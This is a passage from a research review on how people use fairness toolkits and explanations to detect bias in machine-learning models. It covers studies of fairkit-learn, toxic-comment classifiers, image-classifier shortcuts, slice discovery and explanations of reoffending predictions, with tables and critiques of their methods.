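In *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?*, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023) tested their own toolkit, fairkit-learn, by measuring whether people ended up with fairer models, which interviews can't show. For a homework assignment, 54 software engineering students used scikit-learn, AI Fairness 360 and fairkit-learn, with a different dataset for each tool. With each tool, they looked for the most accurate model, the fairest model and the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

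Fairkit-learn trains many models and shows only those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model in the search is better on one chosen measure without being worse on the other. In an example from *Fairkit-learn* (Johnson and Brun, 2022), a search through about 80 models that predict reoffending leaves seven. Choosing the fairest of the seven instead of the most accurate lowers accuracy from 68% to 63% and raises the disparate impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.69. The user still has to decide whether the gain in fairness is worth the loss of accuracy.

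The table gives the averages from the study's 2020 preprint. Smaller gaps and disparate impact ratios closer to 1 are better. The error-rate gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Goal and tool | Error-rate gap | Selection-rate gap | Disparate impact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest: scikit-learn | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.570 | 0.734 |
| Fairest: AI Fairness 360 | 0.079 | 0.200 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
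| Fairest: fairkit-learn | 0.116 | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
| Balanced: scikit-learn | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.533 | 0.747 |
| Balanced: AI Fairness 360 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Balanced: fairkit-learn | 0.086 | 0.229 | 0.829 | 0.815 |

Fairkit-learn and AI Fairness 360 both clearly outperformed scikit-learn on error rates and disparate impact. AI Fairness 360 did best when students wanted only fairness. Johnson and colleagues conclude that fairkit-learn gives the best balance between fairness and accuracy, but its lead over AI Fairness 360 is small, and its models were slightly less accurate.

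The selection-rate gap barely changed, although disparate impact compares the same two rates. This may be because the toolkits led students to models that approved more people overall. For example, selection rates of 50% and 28% differ by 22 points and have a ratio of 0.56. Rates of 80% and 58% also differ by 22 points, but their ratio is 0.73. A student who looked only at the ratio would see a large improvement.

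When asked for the fairest model, Fairkit-learn users also chose models that were less accurate and had a larger error-rate gap than those they chose when asked for a balance. They had the same tool and data for both requests, so at least some of them probably passed over better models. Others may have been trying to improve a different metric. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes failed to select the fairest model even when they had the relevant information.

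Measuring the models reveals such failures without relying on what people say about their work. It could also have shown how much harm the participants in Deng and colleagues' study did by dropping sex from the data, which the interviews could not show. But the score covers only the last part of the work. Johnson and colleagues had already chosen the datasets, privileged groups and metrics, so students could do well without asking whether the prediction was worth making or whom it might hurt. Fairkit-learn also automates much of the search, so a good model may be due more to the software than to the student's understanding.

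The students' written reasons help with this last problem. When they had to find the fairest model with scikit-learn, which has no fairness metrics, 21 of the 25 who used a metric relied on accuracy or a related metric. Eight picked a model because it had the highest accuracy, while three took lower accuracy as a sign of fairness because they believed that one had to be sacrificed for the other. Any of them could have picked a fair model by luck, and its score would not have shown that their way of choosing was unsound.

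## Practitioners choosing between toxic-comment classifiers

Toolkits like AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn compare groups using a column of data, such as sex or race. A written comment has no such column, so bias tools for text usually look for identity words, such as "gay" or "Muslim". In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three models to deploy for detecting toxic comments, meaning comments intended to demean people. Participants chose again after each new page of results, and many changed their minds. Everyone saw the pages in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of a particular metric from that of seeing more information.

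### Three classifiers, two of them almost alike

The practitioners came from four US institutions in academia and industry. Twelve had some work experience or education in AI fairness, and two had done extensive research on it. All of them had to imagine building a platform where colleagues and friends post announcements.

All three models started from BERT, a language model released in 2018, and learned from about 1.8 million online comments, 8% of them toxic. Model A had standard training. The researchers used a method that one of them had co-developed to train Model B for individual fairness, so that it would treat sentences alike if they differed only in an identity word. They trained Model C for group fairness by requiring a minimum accuracy on each of six groups of comments that mentioned particular identities.

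Because most comments are harmless, a model that flags nothing would be about 90% accurate. The researchers therefore also reported balanced accuracy, the average of toxic accuracy (the share of toxic comments flagged) and non-toxic accuracy (the share of harmless comments left alone). A model that flags nothing scores 50% on this measure.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
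| Comments whose label stays the same when the identity word changes | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| Average gap in balanced accuracy between identity groups and all comments (points) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Models B and C are almost equally fair by both measures. Model B scores slightly better on the group measure, although Model C was the one trained for group fairness.

### What changing one word reveals

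A word-swap test is a flip test for text. It changes only the identity word in a sentence. One of the study's sentences is a sarcastic remark that a certain kind of man "is always innocent, even when he's guilty". The table shows how the models labeled this sentence with three different identity words, and how often comments containing each word were toxic in the training data.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C | Toxic share in training data |
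|---|---|---|---|---|
| bisexual | Toxic | Non-toxic | Toxic | 20% |
| jewish | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | 12% |
| white | Toxic | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | 22% |

Model A flags the sentence for two of the words but not the third. A likely reason is that a model can learn to treat a word as evidence of toxicity if the word often appears in toxic comments. In the training data, 30% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 6% of those containing "canadian". Model A's answers fit this explanation, although three words are too few to confirm it.

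A group average can hide cases where changing the identity term in a comment changes the model's prediction. Suppose 100 harmless comments mention bisexual people, another 100 mention Jewish people, and a model wrongly flags 20 in each group. Non-toxic accuracy is 80% for both, so a dashboard shows no gap. But the model may flag one sentence only when it contains "bisexual" and another only when it contains "Jewish". Swapping the two terms would reveal both problems. Swapping also keeps the rest of the comment fixed, whereas a gap between group averages may arise because one group's comments are harder to classify.

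An inaccurate model can pass a word-swap test, since a model that never flags anything would always pass. The test also assumes that the identity word should not affect the answer. Another sentence in the study was a question about whether "real americans" meant white, gay or Latino men. With "white", it reads as a complaint about who counts as American, but with "gay" the meaning is less clear, so a different label might be reasonable. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend a separate metric for sentences that may be toxic about some groups but not others.

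### How the choices moved

The first page showed overall accuracy. The second showed accuracy on comments that mentioned certain groups, such as Black people or disabled people. The third showed four sentences with different identity words. Participants then ran ten checks of their own and made a final choice.

| Choice after seeing | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
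| Accuracy on identity groups | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sentences with swapped words | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Results of their own checks | 9 | 11 | 4 |

At least 11 people must have changed their choice after the second page, and at least 14 after the third. One participant chose Model A every time, and another switched from A to C to B and back to C.

Support for Model C fell from 12 participants to one when participants saw the swapped words, although the model is almost as consistent as Model B across the wider set of comments. The example sentences probably made the difference between the two models look larger than it was. A tool could reduce this risk by showing the overall consistency rate beside the examples.

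### Missing toxic comments or flagging harmless ones

After the first page, 17 of the 21 people who chose Model A did so because it caught the most toxic comments. One wrote that "we would rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict". The three who chose another model were more concerned about flagging harmless posts, and one pointed out that platforms had angered users by taking such posts down. Which mistake is worse depends partly on whether the platform deletes flagged comments or only marks them, and some participants said they were unsure how to weigh the two mistakes.

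The second page showed that, among comments containing "african", "african american" or "black", Model A flagged 94.2% of the toxic ones but left only 59.5% of the harmless ones unflagged. If 20 of every 100 such comments are toxic, roughly the share in the training data, Model A would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 32, so most of the comments it flagged would be harmless.

Ten participants still chose Model A, all because it caught toxic comments about minorities. One praised its "great recall" (another name for toxic accuracy) for these groups. But that figure was high partly because the model tended to flag comments that mentioned the groups, toxic or not. The display may have encouraged the mistake, because it used a green triangle when a model did better on a group than overall and a red one when it did worse, which made higher toxic accuracy look good. To be fair by this measure,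 a model should have only small triangles, whatever their colour.

### Whether an identity word should matter

Most participants who chose Model B after the third page did so because its answers stayed the same when the identity word changed. One instead wrote that Model B was the most accurate because none of the sentences was toxic. Another participant found most of the sentences "a little toxic", complained that Model B labeled everything non-toxic, and chose Model A.

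The researchers did not check whether participants agreed on what was toxic. They therefore could not report detection accuracy or determine how much of the disagreement was about fairness rather than the sentences themselves.

### The words participants tested

Participants could run their ten checks with the examples provided or with their own words and sentences. They ran 62 checks on groups they had defined and 97 word-swap checks with their own words or sentences, though 54 of those 97 kept a sentence the researchers had supplied. If everyone completed all ten checks, about a third of the checks used the examples unchanged.

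Some participants drew on personal experience. One had often seen obviously toxic comments get past filters and tried to write similar ones. Others picked groups that had suffered discrimination, took sentences from the news, or tried to trick the models with ambiguous words such as "short". Ashktorab and colleagues recommend diverse teams because people with different backgrounds may test for different problems. Interviews with ChatGPT users in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) support this idea. Most of these users recognised bias because they knew the topic, and one said that belonging to an oppressed group made sexism and racism more noticeable.

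When participants defined groups, 81% of their checks combined different identities of the same kind, such as "liberal, democrat, progressive, socialist". Another 14% used near-synonyms, such as "elderly" and "old person", and 5% mixed categories, such as "BIPOC" and "transgender".

Combining identities into one group can hide bias against one of them. In the training data, "black" appears in about nine times as many comments as "asian". If a participant entered both as one group and the data used for the check had the same proportions, accuracy on comments about Asian people could fall by 30 points while accuracy for the whole group fell by only about three. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that tools show how similar the comments in a group are and how much they overlap. Showing the number of comments for each word would also help.

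Participants found it hard to think of tests. They ranked the ready-made group examples as the most helpful way to judge fairness and defining their own groups as the least helpful. Many of the sentences they wrote were plainly hateful or plainly harmless. Such sentences can expose an obvious fault, but they don't test how a classifier handles comments that are offensive only when they are about certain groups.

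### What the fixed order leaves open

Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that the metrics people see affect which model they consider fair. In their limitations section, however, they say that they did not investigate this effect and that the first three pages were meant as a tutorial. They suggest another experiment that accounts for order.

When participants reached the page with the swapped words, they had already seen overall accuracy and group results, so they may have chosen Model B on the combined evidence. They may also have given most weight to what they saw last. Being asked the same question after every page could also have suggested that a new answer was expected. The final choices don't show which explanation is right, because participants made them after seeing all three pages and doing their own checks.

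Randomising the order would help, but three pages have six possible orders, which leaves only four people per order in a study of 24. Alternatively, each participant could see only one page. Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues used this kind of design in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, where 60 non-experts looked for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Each person used either a basic interface, one for masking parts of images, or one for filtering captions. The interface affected what people noticed and how they interpreted the model's behaviour. This supports the general idea that displays influence judgments, although the study compared ways of exploring a model rather than fairness metrics.

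### Crowd workers and "no matter what" statements

A tool can summarise a word-swap test in one statement instead of showing individual sentences. In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024) tested whether crowd workers could use such statements to rank models by gender bias. Their method generates "alterfactual" explanations, which change words that should be irrelevant and show that the prediction stays the same, the reverse of counterfactual explanations.

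The researchers changed the gender words in 500 comments and summarised the results for each model. According to one statement, the system's decisions "remained the same for 1.8% of the time" no matter how the genders were changed. Workers saw statements for two models and chose the model they thought was less biased. They were US adults with a bachelor's degree, and earned 50 cents for about two minutes' work plus a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

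The researchers excluded 29 of 149 workers for spending ten seconds or less on the task, failing an attention check, or both. They used time only to exclude workers and did not report how long the others took, so the study gives no evidence about how fast people read explanations.

The paper reports t-tests against guessing but not the percentage of correct answers. For answers scored as right or wrong, the percentage follows from the test statistic:

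t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of people. The paper lists 45, 36 and 39 as degrees of freedom, but these add up to the 120 workers who remained, so they are probably the numbers of people. If so, whole numbers of correct answers closely reproduce all three published results.

| Bias scores of the two models | Workers | Correct answers (calculated) |
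|---|---|---|
| 17.1% and 0.7% | 45 | 29 (64%) |
| 17.1% and 5.5% | 36 | 26 (72%) |
| 5.5% and 0.7% | 39 | 35 (90%) |

Overall, 75% of answers were correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Surprisingly, workers did worst (64%) on the pair with the largest difference in bias and best (90%) on the pair with the smallest. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), and the paper does not explain it.

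The task was also narrower than judging a model's fairness. A worker only had to realise that a higher percentage of unchanged decisions meant less bias, then pick the larger number. The attention check tested much the same idea by asking whether a system was biased if it treated "this man is ugly" and "this woman is ugly" alike. Removing people who failed it probably raised the accuracy, because Nguyen and colleagues found that those who passed did better. They conclude that users need a minimal understanding of bias.

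The wording may have been misleading too. Taken literally, the 1.8% statement means that changing gender words altered 98% of the model's decisions, which is hard to reconcile with bias scores of at most 17.1%. The figure may instead be the share of comments for which the algorithm found a valid example, which requires both that the decision stay the same and that the model's confidence stay within five percentage points.

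### Word swaps in language models

A toxicity classifier gives one of two labels, but a language model can continue the same prompt in many ways. Practitioners struggle to measure bias in such systems. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) describes hour-long interviews with 12 practitioners who worked on search engines, chatbots and content moderation. A later paper, *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), finds that practitioners often cannot use public measurement tools, even when they want to. The interviews covered people's work and did not test how well they detect bias. The participants in the more recent experiments with new tools were students and crowd workers.

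*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeTracer, a tool that swaps groups of words in a prompt and merges hundreds of continuations into a branching diagram. For example, it can fill in "[name] decided to work as" with male and female names, then compare the jobs that follow. Seven computer science students tried it in one-hour sessions with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. They expected some bias but were surprised by the range of stereotypes, with "nurse" and "waitress" mostly following female names and "mechanic" and "carpenter" following male ones.

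The students gave TreeTracer a usability score of 76.9 out of 100, compared with an industry average of 68. The study did not measure accuracy or time on task. Everyone used an older tool first and then had a guided tour of TreeTracer, so the study has the same order problem as Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment. Pelossi and colleagues say the new tool reduced cognitive load, but they report no direct measurement of it.

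*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* provides much more data on how people judge such differences. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters per group, and choose between two actions in everyday situations. This is less controlled than swapping a word, because the characters also differed in name, background and personality. The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases in which groups had behaved differently and asked which case deserved priority in a bias review, collecting 8,010 choices.

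When different participants saw the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Across all the choices, however, participants gave higher priority to cases in which every character in a group did the same thing, even after the analysis allowed for the size of the difference between groups. Some explained that such uniformity seemed implausible.

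In their written explanations, participants disagreed, as in the toxicity study, over whether identity should affect the outcome. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that the AI had made women look scared, while another thought the behaviour fitted. In 40 explanations, participants flagged a difference because it matched a stereotype, and in 28 they dismissed one because it seemed realistic. A few participants rejected a result because it contradicted their own stereotypes. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children.

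## Practitioners looking for wrongly learned patterns in image classifiers

Replacing one word in a comment shows whether a text classifier relies on that word. Image classifiers are harder to test this way, because changing someone's clothes or the room behind them in a photo takes much more work. An image classifier can therefore rely on such details without anyone noticing. In experiments with bird photos, computer-drawn animals and everyday scenes, people found some wrongly learned patterns but often overlooked those that caused no visible errors. In one study, about half of the weaknesses they described turned out not to be real.

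### How a shortcut becomes bias against a group

A classifier trained to recognise doctors in photographs can do well by detecting white coats if most of the doctors in its training photos wear them. Researchers call this a shortcut, or spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the model should recognise.

Suppose the model recognises 95% of doctors who wear a coat and 20% of those who don't. In new photos, 90 of 100 male doctors and 60 of 100 female doctors wear one:

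men recognised = 0.95 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 87.5

women recognised = 0.95 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 65

The model doesn't use gender, but its true positive rate is 22.5 points lower for women. A fairness metric would show this gap if the photos had gender labels, but it wouldn't show that the coat caused it.

Such gaps also occur in real data. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training a model to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. With standard training, the model was 94.9% accurate on average but only 47.7% accurate for the worst group. Few of the blond people in the photos are men, so a model can do well by detecting women instead of blond hair.

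### Eighteen practitioners and a faulty bird classifier

Agathe Balayn, who led the toolkit interviews at Delft, had earlier studied how practitioners search for shortcuts. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise ten bird species and planted faults in it by choosing which photos it learned from.

| Species | What the model learned | Result on the test photos |
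|---|---|---|
| Gila woodpecker | Cactus, present in every training photo | Errors when there is no cactus |
| Pine grosbeak | Red, the colour of the males | Errors on the yellow females |
| Monk parakeet | Green | Correct answers from colour alone |
| Hooded merganser | Water | Correct answers from the background |

The grosbeak fault most resembles discrimination between people, since the model learned from males and therefore fails on females. This fault and the woodpecker fault show up in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each species for another. The other two don't, because the shortcuts also work on the test photos.

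Eighteen practitioners were told that an intern had left the model behind. Each had an hour to decide whether a company could deploy it and what to improve, thinking aloud as they worked. Seven had more than four years' experience building image models, five had less, and six had built at most one.

They used a prototype that showed saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Crowd workers had labeled the highlighted areas with words such as "cactus" or "wing", so the tool could also explain a prediction in text and list the features that the model used most across many photos. A reference page described what an expert would look for in each species.

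### How practitioners combined the explanations

Participants worked in different orders, but two routes were common. Some opened a cell of the confusion matrix where the model had mixed up two species, then compared the photos and saliency maps of correct and incorrect predictions. Once they suspected a feature was causing the errors, they checked it against more photos or the list of features. Others started with the list, noticed an odd entry such as "water", and looked at a few photos to see whether it mattered.

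The lists were better for finding frequent shortcuts, and the photos were better for explaining rare errors. For example, the list showed that the model relied on red to recognise pine grosbeaks, but only the photo showed why it had mistaken an American goldfinch for one. The picture's brightness had made something in it look red.

All but one participant preferred visual explanations to text, because they could take in several at a glance. None of them knew much about birds, so they also used the text labels to work out what a highlighted area meant and compared it with the reference page. About half also searched for particular features, for instance to check whether one appeared only in photos with a certain mistake. Most of the experienced practitioners stuck to saliency maps, which they already knew, while the others moved more freely between explanations.

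Participants scored one point for identifying a fault and a suitable correction, or half a point for the fault alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. Balayn and colleagues describe two-thirds of participants as successful but don't say what score this required.

These scores overstate what people found unaided, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with participants after letting them explore. Participants did not think of faults behind correct predictions until someone prompted them, although a few came across one by accident. The charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults each. If the average leaves them out too, the average for all 18 participants would be about 3.

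### What misled the others

The beginners who found at most one fault did not know where to start or what to do next. The three experienced participants with low scores had a different idea of debugging and did not want to examine the model's features. More guidance might help the beginners, since struggling participants succeeded once they heard how others had used the explanations.

Other participants drew the wrong conclusions from what they saw. Some assumed that any feature behind a correct prediction must be good, and that features behind wrong predictions must be bad. By this reasoning, a model can rely on a cactus to recognise a woodpecker as long as its answer is right. Some settled on an explanation after a few photos and didn't check it further. One decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species, looked for photos that fitted, and then stopped. This conclusion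 was partly true but too general to help anyone correct the model.

Participants rarely questioned the explanations. Only two asked how the tool produced the saliency maps, and nobody considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise. Kaur and colleagues planted errors in census data and found similar trust in feature charts.

The least experienced participants also dismissed some errors as too rare to matter. Experienced participants objected that an error can be rare simply because the data contain few such cases. This matters especially for bias against minorities. If ten of 1,000 people in a test set belong to a minority and the model misclassifies eight of them, those errors affect less than 1% of the data but 80% of the group.

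Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without explanations. Participants might have found many of the same faults by looking only at the photos and the model's answers.

### Why researchers plant a bias and add a plain baseline

Researchers rarely have a ground truth about which features a model uses in ordinary photographs. Participants also bring their own knowledge. For example, in an earlier experiment with animal photos, some began to reason about horse-riding equipment.

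*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) avoids both problems by using two invented animals made of blocks. Stretchy has both pairs of arms extended outwards, while Peaky has one pair moved inwards. Researchers can vary the arms, colour, rotation and background separately, and can make one animal blue more often than the other. Some arm positions are ambiguous, so the planted clues can also help a model tell the animals apart.

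Planting a bias in the data does not guarantee that the model will learn it. In a follow-up study, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) therefore changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the predictions moved. Changing the colour reversed 7.1% of predictions, and changing the background reversed 2.6%. The colour changes moved the model's score in a consistent direction and explained 75% of the variation in that movement. The background changes explained less than 1%, so their effect was essentially random. The researchers could then treat colour as relevant and background as irrelevant when they marked people's answers.

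A study also needs a baseline, which shows how well people do with the simplest reasonable alternative. The baseline here was a grid of example images sorted by the model's prediction, with no further explanation. This is realistic because people often discover biases by looking at what a model does. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Twitter users, who noticed that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

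In the 2021 study, 30 people with academic degrees examined a grid of 150 images and judged whether the model used certain patterns. Most (83%) recognised that it used the arms, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. The planted biases were therefore hard enough to find in the grid that a better display could produce a measurable improvement.

In the follow-up, 240 people each saw one of three displays. Some saw the grid. Others saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the model's answer changed. The rest saw "concepts", sets of images with highlighted areas that produced similar activity inside the model. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

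| Display | Participants analysed | Correct overall | Correct on colour (relevant) | Correct on background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of examples | 71 | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The 84.5% result for counterfactual images is not strong evidence that they help, because the grid did almost as well and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .441). The counterfactual images made the colour bias easier to find but caused more false alarms about the background, because it changed slightly along with the animal. People who used the concepts display did worse than guessing. Many expected the tool to highlight a relevant feature cleanly, but colour, shape and rotation all occupy the same pixels.

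The comparison may still favour the two more elaborate displays. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding or looked copied. This removed 18 people who saw counterfactual images and 21 who saw concepts, but only nine who saw the grid. If those people would have done badly, excluding them raised scores most for the more confusing displays.

Many participants who missed the colour bias expected a rule without exceptions. One argued that colour could not matter because both animals came in blue. The same mistake could lead someone to conclude that a hiring model has no gender bias because it recommends some women. Participants who thought in terms of likelihood handled mixed examples better.

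### Describing the groups on which a model fails

Researchers planted the faults in both the bird study and the block-animal studies. A practitioner with a real model may not know what faults it has, or have labels for the groups on which it might perform badly. Slice discovery algorithms are meant to help by collecting similar-looking images on which the model makes many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in each collection, or slice, have in common.

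Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this correctly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* Nari Johnson led this team, which is separate from the one behind fairkit-learn. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos, without planting any errors, and produced 60 slices for five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, supplied 20 slices each. Both convert each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers, and look for clusters with many errors. The other 20 slices, used as a baseline, contained random photos in which the model had missed the object.

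Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each described 12 slices, without knowing where the slices came from. For each slice, they saw up to 20 photos with the errors outlined in red and wrote down one group they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". They reported taking 30 to 55 minutes in total, at most five minutes per slice. Three students described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions.

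The researchers checked each description on a new sample of photos that matched it:

performance gap = accuracy on the object in general − accuracy on photos matching the description

A description counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The team found enough matching photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those 136 (51%) were correct.

The researchers had difficulty finding a fair sample because CLIP, the model they used to search for photos by matching text with images, tended to return easy ones. The object detector recognised broccoli in 88% of the photos that CLIP ranked highest, compared with 58% of all broccoli photos. In the main analysis, the researchers allowed for this by using CLIP to choose both samples in the comparison. They also tried two other methods, and the table shows how much the results varied.

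| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions, main method | Range across three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20–48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41–67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53–89% |
| All | 51% | 37–68% |

The ranking stayed the same, but only Domino was significantly better than random errors in the main analysis. The tests treated the descriptions as independent, although the same 15 students wrote them and several described the same slice, so the p-value of 0.0007 somewhat overstates the evidence. The baseline also shows that people can sometimes find a real weakness just by looking through a model's mistakes.

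### Convincing slices and conflicting descriptions

Earlier researchers often judged these algorithms by whether a slice seemed coherent, meaning one description fitted most of its photos. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between coherence and correctness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

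A coherent slice can mislead because the algorithm is designed to select errors. Suppose the data contain 200 photos of giraffes with zebras, and the model recognises the giraffe in 170 of them, or 85%. An algorithm could pick 15 of the 30 failures and five successes. A student would see the model fail on three-quarters of these photos and reasonably conclude that zebras cause problems. But the model's accuracy on all giraffe photos is 83%, so it does slightly better when zebras are present.

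Students also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from the two algorithms. For 12 slices, they gave three different descriptions. Actual disagreement may be higher, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

Two different descriptions of a slice can both be correct if the model has several weaknesses or the groups overlap. But a company that asks only one person to interpret a slice may collect new training photos for a group that doesn't need them. Several students asked to see more photos, and one wanted to search for others to test a description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people do this and show them examples that contradict their ideas as well as ones that fit.

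### Why agreeing with a report is weaker evidence

Software can also write the description. DEXTER generates images that a classifier assigns strongly to one class, captions them, and has a language model write a report on which features the classifier appears to rely on and whether it is biased. Carnemolla and colleagues tested it on two models that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One model learned from balanced photos. The team planted a gender bias in the other model's training photos by including too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

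The researchers asked 100 crowd workers to rate four reports from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 4.01. But the researchers told workers in the questions whether the classifier was biased before asking whether the report identified this accurately, so workers did not have to find the bias or decide whether it existed. The 30 people in the *Two4Two* study were also told of possible patterns, but they had to judge from the images which ones were real. Fewer than half confirmed the colour bias.

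The workers also never rated a report that reached the wrong verdict. Both reports on the biased model called it biased, and both reports on the balanced model found no significant bias. The ratings therefore can't show whether workers would have rejected a false report. How much agreement reveals depends on this:

strength of evidence = share who accept a true report / share who accept a false report

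Suppose 90% of people accept a true report and 80% accept a false one. The ratio is 1.1, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the report is right. If 45% of people name a certain bias unaided when it exists and 5% name it when it doesn't, the ratio is 9, so each answer naming the bias is much stronger evidence, even though fewer people give the right answer.

The workers may not have read closely. They took an average of 10.3 minutes to answer 15 questions about images and rate the four reports, or about 33 seconds per answer, and they also had to justify their answers in writing. They gave the highest average rating, 4.20, to the report on the biased model's younger group, even though its conclusion discusses skin tone and facial features first and then mentions only a "slight focus" on male subjects. Workers earned 50 cents for the task, with no mention of a reward for accuracy,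 whereas Sixt and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each correct answer.

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the reports without human raters, and this test gives better evidence for them. They took the most prominent visual detail from reports on 30 kinds of object and added it to the instructions for an image generator. The share of generated images that the classifier assigned to the intended class rose from 65% to 81%. This supports the claim that the reports describe features the classifier uses, but not the claim that people can use them to find a bias.

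In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested how much it helps to know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

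| Display | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

No display led uninformed participants to clearly reject the faulty models. Informed participants clearly rejected them only with the concept test, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as a text tag in the corner of a photo. Because the user has to name the concept, the test can only check for patterns the user already suspects.

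Some participants may have noticed the shortcut and recommended the model anyway. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The warning also lowered the median rating of sound models from 4 to 3, both with predictions alone and with the concept test.

Saliency maps can also seem to confirm a wrong suspicion. In separate computer tests, Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to dog photos and scored how closely saliency maps matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The four mapping methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for models that ignored it. An engineer who already suspected the tag could look at the map for a model that ignored it and believe that the model relied on it.

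## Lay readers judging explanations of single decisions

Most experiments that compare explanations of single decisions recruit lay people online, not practitioners. Few of these people have had to approve or repair a model, so their answers can't show what a practitioner would catch. But researchers can recruit hundreds of them, enough to compare several ways of explaining the same decision, while a study of 11 or 16 practitioners is too small for that. In these experiments, people rated a prediction as less fair when the explanation explicitly stated that race had changed it, and clearer charts were associated with slightly lower trust in a biased loan model. The evidence that people could tell a biased model from a fair one is much weaker.

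### Four ways to explain a prediction of reoffending

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 US crowd workers how fairly software had predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The software was a logistic regression that used five features from the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida: race, age, seriousness of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. Each participant judged six defendants and saw one style of explanation throughout. The table shows the four styles for Iliana, an African-American defendant under 30 who the model predicted would reoffend.

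| Style | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How much each feature counts in the model | One plus sign for being African-American, four for being 18–29 |
| Demographic | How often people in each category reoffended | 55% of African-American and 40% of Caucasian defendants |
| Sensitivity | Changes that would reverse the prediction | "Not likely to reoffend" if Iliana were Caucasian |
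| Case | What happened to people with identical features | 6 of 10 reoffended |

Influence and demographic explanations describe the whole model or its data, while sensitivity and case explanations justify one prediction.

The researchers tested whether people noticed bias in the model as a whole by having half the participants judge a model trained on the raw data, in which being African-American raised the predicted risk. The other half judged a model trained on data that the researchers had altered to remove most of this effect. To test whether people noticed bias in particular cases, the researchers included two predictions among each participant's six cases that would reverse if only the defendant's race changed.

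Such cases were rare, with only 23 among about 1,000 test cases. The reason lies in how logistic regression uses race. It adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of reoffending:

log(p / (1 − p)) = contributions of other features + 0.177 if African-American

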